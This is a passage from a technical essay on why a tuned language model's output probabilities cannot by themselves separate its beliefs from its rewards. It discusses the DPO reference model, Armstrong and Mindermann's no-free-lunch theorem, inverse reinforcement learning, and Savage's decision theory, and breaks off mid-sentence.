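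Ortega takes the prior as given, and a single posterior reveals little about it. Suppose the prior is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the signal z has a probability of 0.25 if the answer is "yes", 1 if it is "no" and ⅓ if it is "unsure". Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A uniform prior gives the same posterior if those three probabilities are 1, ½ and ⅙. The posteriors for every possible signal, together with how often each signal occurs, would determine the prior, because the prior is their weighted average, but a tuned model supplies only one posterior.

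### What the DPO theorem makes unique

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons of answers without fitting a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x,b) − r(x,a)))

DPO replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a reference model the developer chooses, and adjusts π to fit the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues had to show that this substitution does not exclude any rewards that matter.

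"Direct Preference Optimization" calls two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, so they can be treated as one class. Theorem 1 states that if the reference model is positive everywhere and β is positive, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives a reward of this form.

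A further proposition is that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose a class contained two, with policies π and π′. The rewards would differ by some f(x), so π′ would equal π exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero.

The proof uses the same π_ref and β on both sides, and uniqueness fails if the reference changes. The rewards for the uniform reference and the reference that leans towards "yes" differ by −0.88, 1.20 and 1.20. These differences are not all equal, so the two rewards belong to different classes, yet each is the unique representative of its class relative to its own reference. The theorem matches rewards with policies once we choose a reference model, but it provides no basis for choosing one over another.

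This is not a defect in DPO as a training method, because the developer knows π_ref and the human comparisons carry information about the reward. The three splits of the bridge policy predict different comparisons. People should prefer "yes" to "no" with probability 0.67 under the uniform split, 0.50 under the split with zero reward, and 0.20 under the split whose reference leans to "yes". Someone with enough comparisons from the people whose judgments shaped the model could therefore tell the splits apart, which is impossible from the finished policy alone.

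### The theorem without a reference model

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) proves an analogous theorem for training with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. The optimal policy p is then the Boltzmann policy for the reward r. Subtracting β log Z(x) from r(x,y), where Z(x) is now the sum of exp(r(x,y)/β) over all outputs y, leaves β log p(y|x), so every equivalence class contains a reward of that form.

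The same policy thus represents the reward class of β log π under this theorem and the reward class of β log(π/π_ref) under Rafailov and colleagues' theorem. Both theorems are correct, so neither can show which reward a model "really" has.

When answers differ in length, there are several candidates for a neutral reference. The entropy bonus, which leaves out the reference, treats all complete answers alike. Another candidate picks every token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and β = 1, it gives a reward about 10.8 higher per token than the entropy bonus does. Compare a one-token answer of probability 0.6 with a twenty-token answer of probability 0.001. Their rewards are −0.51 and −6.91 under the entropy bonus, which favours the short answer, but about 10 and 209 under the random-token reference, which favours the long one.

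*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) adjusts for length by dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, and calls the result a reference-free reward. By the transformation rule, this reward still has a matching reference, which over any finite set of answers is proportional to π raised to the power 1 − 1/L, where L is the answer's length in tokens. Liu and colleagues also try dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the prompt, so the reward measures how much the prompt raises the answer's probability.

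The choice of reference model during training changes the resulting policy. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger reference model could improve the result, but only when it was similar enough to the model being trained. A finished policy can't be used to compare references in this way, because every reference fits it exactly.

### When the most probable answer is not the most rewarded

For two answers a and b, the formula for the optimal policy implies

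log[ π(a|x) / π(b|x) ] = log[ q(a|x) / q(b|x) ] + ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ) / β

If a has the higher reward, it is more probable than b unless the reference's log-odds of b over a exceed the reward gap divided by β. In the bridge example, let a be "no" and b be "yes", with the reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The reference contributes −2.08 to the log-odds of "no" over "yes", and the reward contributes 1.39. The total is −0.69, so "no" is half as probable as "yes" despite its higher reward.

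In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real preference data. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They argue that DPO implicitly assumes that the optimal policy gives the human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, this assumption failed for 45.5% of the preference pairs. The reward term in the equation averaged only 0.20, while the reference term had a standard deviation of 46.69. Even rewards ten times as large would have been small compared with the reference term, which in many cases probably reflects only the length of the responses.

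The failure rate also depends on the reference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and used the result as the reference. The failure rate on the original preference pairs rose to 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, respectively.

They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the assumption fails, which seems too strong. They grant in an appendix that the algebraic substitution behind DPO holds whichever answer is more probable. They argue that DPO keeps pushing the preferred response's probability up without limit, but this happens when each pair in the data is labelled in only one direction. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyse the loss for a whole population of comparisons, in which the less popular answer sometimes wins. If the network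 can represent the true reward, the minimum of that loss is the RLHF policy, regardless of the order of the probabilities. The dispute does not affect the equation itself, and the argument here relies only on the equation.

Trained models show the same divergence. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at β = 0.1 and tested it on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. The log ratio to the training reference was higher for the better answer in 71.8% of pairs. The model's probability alone was higher for the better answer in 49.5%, which is about chance. These two ways of reading the model's preferences must therefore give different results for at least 22% of the pairs. The gap narrowed as the penalty weakened, and at β = 0.005 the figures were 76.6% and 70.4%. Meng and colleagues found that reward and average log-probability per token gave the same order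 for only about half of the pairs in DPO's training data.

### Zero probabilities

The proof at the start of this section divides by q(y|x), but zero probabilities limit the choice of reference in two cases. If q gives an output zero probability and π does not, no finite reward can produce π, because zero times any finite number is zero. If π gives an output zero probability and q does not, the reward would have to be minus infinity. When both are zero, the reward for that output can take any value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a policy identifies rewards only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on events that never happen under that policy.

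The objection matters little for language models because their softmax never returns an exact zero, although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A very small probability does not rule out a reference. One that gives "no" a probability of one in a million only needs a reward of 12.6 for "no" at β = 1. Exact zeros do appear when the user's software discards unlikely tokens before sampling. An observer who treats the truncated distribution as the policy must then choose a reference with the same zeros, but the choice is otherwise still free.

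### Bounded and simple rewards

A more serious objection is that real rewards are not arbitrary numbers. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), for example, assumes a known reference and rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 1, that range excludes two of the three splits in the table, because the rewards span 1.79 with the uniform reference and 1.39 with the reference that leans to "yes". Only the split with zero reward fits.

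The exclusion depends on knowing β. At β = 0.5, the spans shrink to 0.90 and 0.69, and all three splits fit. If rewards span at most B, tuning can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the value that Yang and colleagues used, this factor is about 22,000, a limit that excludes few reference models for short answers.

Even a tight bound does not determine which answer has the highest reward. At β = 1, a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for the other answers satisfies the bound and corresponds to the reference (0.74, 0.14, 0.12). Every other ranking of the three answers by reward is also possible within the bound. As B/β gets smaller, the permitted references get closer to the policy, so applying the bound means attributing more of the policy to belief, which would be a mistake if the true reward were large.

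Gopalan and colleagues identify a different limit. Theorem 1 assumes that a policy can be any distribution, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it cannot represent most rewards as implicit rewards. In their smallest example, the policy over three responses is proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), where θ is the only parameter, and the reference has θ = 0. The implicit reward is always a multiple of (1, −1, 0) plus a constant, so no value of θ can represent true rewards of 2, 3 and 1.

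This restricts what training can achieve from a given reference, but it restricts the choice of reference for a finished policy much less. Suppose the policy has θ = 1 and the reference must come from the same small family. A reference with θ = 0 implies a reward that favours the first response over the second, and a reference with θ = 2 implies the opposite. A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, but even one is enough to leave open which response the reward favours.

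Restrictions on the content of the reward can rule out more splits. Suppose an observer assumes that tuning rewarded or punished "unsure" but treated "yes" and "no" alike. The reference must then give "yes" twice the probability of "no", whatever β is, so the assumption identifies the relative strength of the two beliefs. It does not determine whether the reward encourages or discourages "unsure". The reward discourages it if the reference is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and encourages it if the reference is (0.66, 0.33, 0.01). The 2-to-1 ratio also depends on the assumption, and would be wrong if human raters had liked hearing "yes". The next section examines the proposal to choose the simplest split, which still requires a reason to think that the simplest split is the true one.

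## The no-free-lunch result for inferring a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour is consistent with any preferences at all if the observer does not assume that the person is rational. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The result is a no-free-lunch theorem, which is a proof that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions. They also argued that favouring the simplest of the splits that fit a policy does not solve the problem.

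The splits in the previous section varied the reference model and the reward, but always combined them with the softmax formula. Armstrong and Mindermann also leave open how preferences produce behaviour, so the formula becomes another unknown.

### Planners and compatible pairs

An agent moves between states and chooses an action in each one. The observer knows the environment, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The observer also knows the agent's whole policy π. In the theorem π is deterministic, so it names exactly one action for each state. Two things remain unknown:

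- The reward R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state.
- The planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy.

The planner covers everything between wanting something and acting, including skill, mistakes, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward. The converse part states that for any planner p that can produce π, some reward R gives p(R) = π, which is true by definition. The constructions in the previous two sections are examples of the converse part, because a softmax planner with a fixed reference model can produce any policy with positive probabilities.

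Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial. The theorem is still useful because it shows where information about preferences has to come from. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. This expression has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

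### Three degenerate pairs

Three compatible planner-reward pairs exist for every policy π. To define them, let R_π be the reward that gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to all other actions.

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward. It is compatible with π when the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its matching reward is R_π.
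- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its matching reward is −R_π.

Suppose a model always answers "yes" to the bridge question. Under the indifferent planner, the model says "yes" but has no preferences. Under the greedy planner, it values only saying "yes", so it does. Under the anti-greedy planner, "yes" is the only answer it disfavours, but it gives that answer anyway.

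The anti-greedy pair comes from an operation that works on any pair (p, R). It replaces R with −R and p with −p, the planner that treats each reward the way p treats the negative of that reward. Since (−p)(−R) = p(R), the policy stays the same. For example, the operation turns a sensible account of someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it into an account of someone who wants to be poor and is as bad at that as the original person is good at getting money.

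### The cost of a wrong guess

Someone might use the inferred reward to choose a policy for a second agent, such as an assistant. That policy's regret is how much less total true reward it earns on average than the best possible policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for every policy, some true reward would make its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

1. Choose the reward R₀ with the largest gap between the best policy's expected total and the worst policy's. That gap is the largest possible regret.
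2. Take any policy, and let v be its expected total under R₀. Its regret is best − v.
3. Under −R₀ every total changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best one. The regret of the chosen policy is now v − worst.
4. The two regrets add up to best − worst, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

By Theorem 1, both R₀ and −R₀ fit the observed behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) first proved the bound, for an agent whose reward signal may be false. In the paper's example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower, but it cannot tell whether that signal or the one for baking cakes is wrong.

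With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret on the bridge question is 2. A second model that always says "yes" has that regret if "yes" is worth −1 and "no" is worth 1. The safest policy is to answer at random, but its regret is still 1.33 if one answer is worth 1 and the other two are worth −1. The observed behaviour cannot rule out these worst cases, but they do not show that a sensible guess usually goes badly.

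### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Everyone would reject the degenerate pairs as accounts of a real person, and simplicity seems like a principled reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A very short program can output a string of a million zeros, but the shortest program for a typical record of a million coin tosses is about as long as the record itself. A simplicity prior gives each object a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is its complexity, so every extra bit halves the weight.

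The argument begins with the simplest compatible pair (p, R), whatever it is.

1. Take the shortest program for (p, R) and add an instruction that applies p to R. The program now outputs π.
2. For the indifferent pair, add an instruction that builds a planner returning π for every input, and attach a reward of zero.
3. For the greedy pair, add an instruction that gives 1 to any action matching π and 0 to the rest, and attach the rule "take the highest".
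4. For the anti-greedy pair, reverse both signs in the greedy pair.

The added instructions have a fixed length, however complicated π is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if these conversions, and reversing both signs in any pair, never add more than c bits. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7), and reversing both signs changes the complexity of any pair by at most c bits (Proposition 8).

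Reversing the signs may not lengthen the program. If a planner searches for the largest value, a programmer can make it search for the smallest instead and store the rewards with opposite signs. Which version is shorter then depends on arbitrary details of notation.

Every step so far is a theorem, but the theorems show only that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum. The reasonable pair, meaning the one that fits human judgments about rationality, might be there too. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not (Conjecture 9). They support this with qualitative arguments because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would nearly solve the original problem.

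They first point out that a reasonable planner-reward pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of this bias for every product. However, the policy has to reproduce the same effects, so this shows only that the pair and the policy are both complicated.

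They next argue that separating bias from preference takes many choices that the policy leaves open. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choices are rational after hearing an argument. This is better evidence, but it is not decisive, because every compatible pair, including the simplest, contains information that the policy does not determine. They also note that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for extracting preferences from behaviour. But nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either, so it is hard to say which would be longer.

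The conjecture probably fails for some agents, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A list of its moves in every possible position would be enormous, and the shortest program that generates the list probably contains the search and the scoring rule as separate parts. So the reasonable pair may be almost the simplest one. But Proposition 8 still applies, so simplicity gives no principled reason to prefer the scoring rule to its negative.

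For language models, file sizes give a rough idea of the complexities. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, and the indifferent pair needs only that file and a few lines of code. A split into a pretrained reference and a log-ratio reward needs two networks, which take up to 28 gigabytes before compression. If tuning made a small, easily described change, the reference and the change together might take little more space than the tuned model alone. If tuning removed information that the reference contained, the split has to include that information and will be longer. Conjecture 9 could therefore be true of some tuned models and false of others.

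### The choice of programming language

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion is false in some languages. A designer could make the single symbol 0 stand for the reasonable pair and give every other pair a very long program. The complexities of an object in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), an anonymous reviewer noted that the constant c in the submitted version might be large and asked for an upper bound. The reviewer also called the assumption about the complexity of the reasonable pair strong and unjustified, but the rebuttal persuaded the reviewer that it was plausible. The final paper gives no bound and requires only that c be intuitively low.

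Ordinary programming languages pass that test for a language model. In Python the extra instructions take perhaps 1,000 bits, which is negligible beside the 112 billion bits of a 7-billion-parameter network. But under the simplicity prior, a difference of 1,000 bits changes the relative probability of two pairs by a factor of 2 to the power 1,000. The prior could favour the reasonable pair over the degenerate pairs by that factor if the reasonable pair were the simplest, but it would favour the degenerate pairs at least as strongly if the reasonable pair were 2,000 bits longer than the simplest. The argument that simplicity cannot exclude the degenerate pairs therefore depends on the conjecture, while the argument that it cannot settle the sign does not.

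Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Also counting running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because the greedy planner has to compute π again for every action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner able to read the reward's code could recognise the pattern and run π just once, and that the indifferent pair never needed the repeated computation. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but an observer can satisfy it by using the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

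### The standard ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder and better-known ambiguity. Its methods normally assume a particular planner, but even then, several rewards can lead to the same policy.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an agent follows a Boltzmann policy at a known temperature in a known environment, its policy identifies the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. The other applies when an action can have several results, and moves reward between those results without changing the average. For example, if a web search is equally likely to return either of two pages, rewards of 1 and 1 lead to the same policy as rewards of 0 and 2. When a model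 only writes text, each token has one possible result, the old text with the token added, so only shaping is possible.

An optimal policy reveals less than a Boltzmann policy because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. If an agent makes a single choice and always says "yes", the observer learns only that "yes" has the highest reward. That is still enough to rule out the reversed reward, which Theorem 1 allows.

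For each assumed planner, the table shows what the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 imply about the rewards for the three complete answers to the bridge question.

| Assumption about the planner | What the policy identifies about the reward |
|---|---|
| Softmax, known reference, known β | All differences between answers |
| Softmax, known reference, unknown positive β | The differences, up to a common scale |
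| Softmax, known reference, β of unknown sign | The differences, up to scale and a reversal of sign |
| Softmax, unknown reference | Nothing |
| Known reference, unknown choice rule | Nothing |

The last row shows the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann's result adds to those of the previous section. Suppose an observer knows that the reference model gave the answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Under the softmax formula with β = 1, the reward for "yes" exceeds the reward for "no" by 1.39. But if the training process doubles the weight of "yes" and halves that of "no" regardless of the reward, a reward of zero also fits. If the training code contains a sign error, the true difference is −1.39. So even an observer who knows the reference model can't identify the reward without also knowing how training used it.

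Measures of ambiguity can miss this layer. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's outputs, and treats the distribution's spread as the degree of non-identifiability. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to connect rewards with choices, so the spread includes uncertainty about the reward given Bradley–Terry, but not uncertainty about whether Bradley–Terry is correct.

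### From human behaviour to language models

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy. This is unrealistic when the observer is studying a person, but nearly true for an open language model. Researchers can give the model any prompt and read the exact output probabilities, although they could never try every prompt.

The planner represents everything that turns a reward into a policy, so it has to include the reference model. For a tuned model, the planner consists of the pretrained network, the training algorithm, the size of the penalty and the point at which training stopped. The beliefs in a split are therefore part of the planner, and they are undetermined if the planner is. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, draws the same conclusion for people, because a person's policy does not determine how to separate their preferences, beliefs and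 biases.

Theorem 1 covers deterministic policies, while language models assign probabilities. Its proof still works, because a planner can return a probability distribution for every reward as easily as a single action. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) states the result for planners that may return probabilities. The sign reversal and the regret bound also hold unchanged for probabilistic policies.

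The greedy planner needs a replacement, because it always picks the top answer. The natural substitute is a softmax planner with a uniform reference. For the running example at β = 1, the three degenerate pairs become:

| Planner | Rewards for "yes", "no" and "unsure" |
|---|---|
| Returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every reward | 0, 0, 0 |
| Softmax with a uniform reference | −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 |
| The same softmax applied to the negative of the reward | 0.51, 1.20, 2.30 |

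The theorem requires rewards between −1 and 1. Adding 1.4 to the rewards in the second row and subtracting 1.4 from those in the third brings them all into that range without changing the policies. The third planner is a softmax with a negative β, like the adversary in Ortega and Braun's axioms.

The original greedy pair also works if the state includes the random number that the software uses for sampling. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if it is below 0.6, "no" if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and "unsure" if it is above 0.9. The policy is then deterministic, and R_π gives 1 to "unsure" only when the number is above 0.9. The model counts as perfectly rational, and its preferred answer depends on the number drawn.

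The assumption of a known environment holds exactly when a model only writes text, but not when it searches the web or runs code, because the results then depend on the outside world. The model may also have mistaken expectations about those results. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour identifies an agent's model of the world. Theorem 1 still applies, because mistaken expectations are part of the planner, and not knowing the environment only adds to the possibilities an observer must consider.

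### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

The theorem covers every planner, and most are absurd. People usually assume that others are at least fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. Shah and colleagues tested how much this assumption helps an algorithm learn an agent's biases from the agent's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of them also chose with random noise. A neural network had to learn the agents' planner and their rewards at the same time. In the main version, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, so that it started close to rational planning. They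 then computed the optimal plan for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward that plan earned.

Averaged over 12 kinds of agent, the result was 86.4% of the maximum with the near-rational start and 2.6% without it. Yet the network without that start predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the main version. An observer who judged the two networks by their predictions would have chosen the one whose inferred reward was almost worthless.

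Learning the biases also obtained more reward than using the same type of network and treating every agent as perfectly rational (67.0%) or as a Boltzmann chooser (79.7%). But Shah and colleagues found that the network's imprecision lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For the perfectly rational agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1%.

Besides near-rationality, Shah and colleagues assumed in these experiments that rewards depended on the square and not on the action taken, so the agent could not be rewarded simply for following its own policy. Without some such limit, assuming near-rationality would favor the greedy pair, in which the agent is perfectly rational and is rewarded for whatever it does. They also assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar grids, and they note that this assumption alone would not exclude the reversed pair.

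Assuming that a language model is perfectly rational can rule out the reversed softmax, but it gives no reason to choose one reference model over another. All three splits in the previous section's table satisfy the assumption, because in each one the policy is the exact optimum for the stated reward, reference and penalty.

An irrational planner can reveal more about an agent's preferences than a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent walks away from a hole whatever its preferences are, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An overly optimistic agent risks going past the hole towards the reward it values more, which reveals its preference. But the observer has to know about the optimism to interpret the choice correctly.

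In practice, observers know planners only approximately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human choice will be free of error, so the important question is whether a small error about the planner causes a small error about the reward. With a softmax planner, this depends on the kind of error. If β is really 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred differences in reward are half their true size but keep their order. If the reference really favours "yes" over "no" by 4 to 1 and the observer assumes equal odds, the observer can get the preference backwards, for example by inferring a difference of 0.69 at β = 1 when the true one is −0.69.

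### Evidence beyond the policy

The theorem applies to an observer who sees only a policy. Developers of a language model also have its weights and a record of its training, and two models with identical outputs can differ in both. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such evidence could help, and illustrate the point with a poker hand.

Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want the money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. An observer could distinguish the two explanations by examining whether her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would need to know what each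 internal quantity represents, and a neural network's weights lack the variable names that might help in a program.

More text from the model does not provide the missing labels. Suppose a researcher asks the model whether it believes that the bridge opened before 1900. The reply is another output, and every planner-reward pair compatible with the whole policy already reproduces it. Armstrong makes the same point about human speech. An observer can account for everything people say about their preferences by treating it as behaviour, as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech, without accepting any of it as true.

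Observers therefore need assumptions about preferences or rationality that behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share many of them because people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that we can use either of two physical theories that make identical predictions. The choice between two rewards that predict the same behaviour matters more, because satisfying them can require opposite actions.

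Armstrong describes an optimistic possibility, in which an algorithm learns the categories of preference and bias from a few labelled examples and can then read psychology papers as information about people and not just as more behaviour. He also describes a pessimistic one, in which the categories are so entangled that the algorithm makes mistakes as soon as it goes beyond those examples. For instance, the anchoring effect of irrelevant numbers is formally very similar to a taste.

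The same difficulty arises with language models. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the bridge question more often when the user has just suggested that the bridge is old. The cause may be a belief (the model treats the suggestion as evidence), a preference (training rewarded agreement) or a bias of the planner (the network tends to repeat what the prompt contains). Labels for other cases would help only if the algorithm generalized correctly from them to this one.

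## The same non-uniqueness in decision theory

Armstrong and Mindermann allowed an agent's planner to be anything. Decision theorists usually fix the planner by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They then try to infer both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's choices. Frank Ramsey described a way to do this in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1954. Savage's method yields a single set of probabilities, but only by assuming something about utility that the choices cannot confirm.

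### Deriving probabilities from choices

Ramsey began with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as whether a coin lands heads.

1. Take two outcomes, one better than the other. If the agent does not mind which of them comes with heads and which with tails, heads has a probability of ½.
2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. If the agent is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Enough comparisons of this kind give a utility scale with an arbitrary zero and unit.
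3. For any other proposition E, find an outcome A that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble "B if E, C if not". Then P(E) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If B is worth 10, C is worth 0 and the gamble is as good as a certain outcome worth 5, the probability of E is ½. This section is about measuring beliefs and desires, not justifying claims about what rational ones are like. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* criticizes decision theorists for seldom separating the two tasks.

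Savage distinguished states, which are ways the world might be, from outcomes, which are what the agent ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ_s p(s) u(f(s)) > Σ_s p(s) u(g(s))

Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from its choices between bets. If an agent would rather win a prize in event E than win the same prize in event F, then E is more probable for that agent. As Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Savage's fourth postulate requires this test to give the same result whatever the prizes are. An observer can then narrow down E's probability as far as desired by comparing E with events made up of many coin tosses. If the agent's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is unique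 apart from its zero and unit.

### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

In Savage's formula, utility depends only on the outcome, so a prize of £100 has to be worth the same in every state. If its value can vary with the state, the probabilities are no longer unique.

Suppose a woman chooses between bets on whether a bridge opened before 1900 ("old") or later ("new"). Her choices fit probabilities of 0.5 for old and 0.5 for new, with utilities of 0, 4 and 10 for winning nothing, £40 and £100. They also fit probabilities of 0.8 for old and 0.2 for new if all her utilities are multiplied by 0.625 when the bridge is old and by 2.5 when it is new.

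| Act | Utility if old, if new | Expected utility at (0.5, 0.5) | Rescaled utility if old, if new | Expected utility at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 if old | 10, 0 | 5 | 6.25, 0 | 5 |
| £100 if new | 0, 10 | 5 | 0, 25 | 5 |
| £40 either way | 4, 4 | 4 | 2.5, 10 | 4 |

On the second account, she thinks the bridge is probably old but values money four times as much if it is new. She might own a hotel beside the bridge that would earn more if the bridge proved old, so extra money would matter less to her in that case.

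The two factors are 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general rule. Let c be any other probability function that is positive wherever p is, and define v(x,s) = u(x) p(s)/c(s). Then c(s) v(x,s) = p(s) u(x) in every state where p is positive, so every act keeps its expected utility.

Choices can reveal some kinds of state-dependence. If the woman would rather bet on "old" for £40 but on "new" for £100, she violates Savage's fourth postulate. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that dropping this postulate gives a general theory of state-dependent expected utility. But multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same factor, and adjusting the probabilities to compensate, leaves every preference unchanged and so violates no postulate. Savage's axioms guarantee that a representation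 with state-independent utility exists, but not that its probabilities and utilities are the agent's own.

It is also unclear which outcomes should count as having a constant value. Suppose a museum sells tokens that it will redeem for £4 if the bridge is old and £1 if it is new. The woman is indifferent between getting one token if the bridge is old and four tokens if it is new, since each bet pays £4 if it wins. An observer who assumed that tokens have a constant value would infer odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "old", while one who assumed the same of pounds would infer even odds.

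One response is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "£100 while the bridge is old" and "£100 while it is new" are different outcomes. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, notes that this is consistent with Ramsey's theory but not with Savage's. Savage's theory requires every outcome to be available in every state, but no act could deliver "£100 while the bridge is old" if the bridge is new. Some methods recover beliefs despite state-dependent utility, but they use evidence beyond choices among acts.

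### Splitting a product and splitting a sum

In Savage's theory, choices reveal the product of a probability and a utility, and the observer has to divide it into factors. A tuned language model presents a sum, because β log π equals β log q plus the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Doubling a state's probability cancels out if the utilities in that state are halved. Doubling an answer's reference probability cancels out if its reward falls by β log 2, which is 0.69 at β = 1. (The normalising constants take care of the totals.)

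The ambiguity is worse for the language model. Halving all the utilities in a state does not change which prizes the agent prefers there, so an observer of the woman's bets can be sure that she likes £100 more than £40. But subtracting different amounts from the rewards for different answers can reverse the order of those rewards, as it did for "yes" and "no" with the three reference models earlier. The observer of the bets has seen the woman choose between several prizes within each state, while an observer of the language model has only one probability for each answer from which to infer both its reference probability and its reward.

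The belief parts also differ in what they assign probabilities to. Savage's theory assigns them to the world outside the agent and not to the agent's own acts, whereas a reference model assigns them to the language model's own outputs. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does allow an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts.

### Preferences over propositions

Savage's method requires preferences between gambles that nobody could offer. One of Broome's examples is a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin toss cannot control the weather. Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in the 1960s, does not use such gambles. Instead, the agent has preferences between propositions, and preferring A to B means, roughly, that the agent would rather learn that A is true than that B is. These propositions include ones about the agent's own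 actions, which have probabilities like any others. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as an advantage for describing an agent that is itself part of the world.

If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability U of "A or B" is a weighted average:

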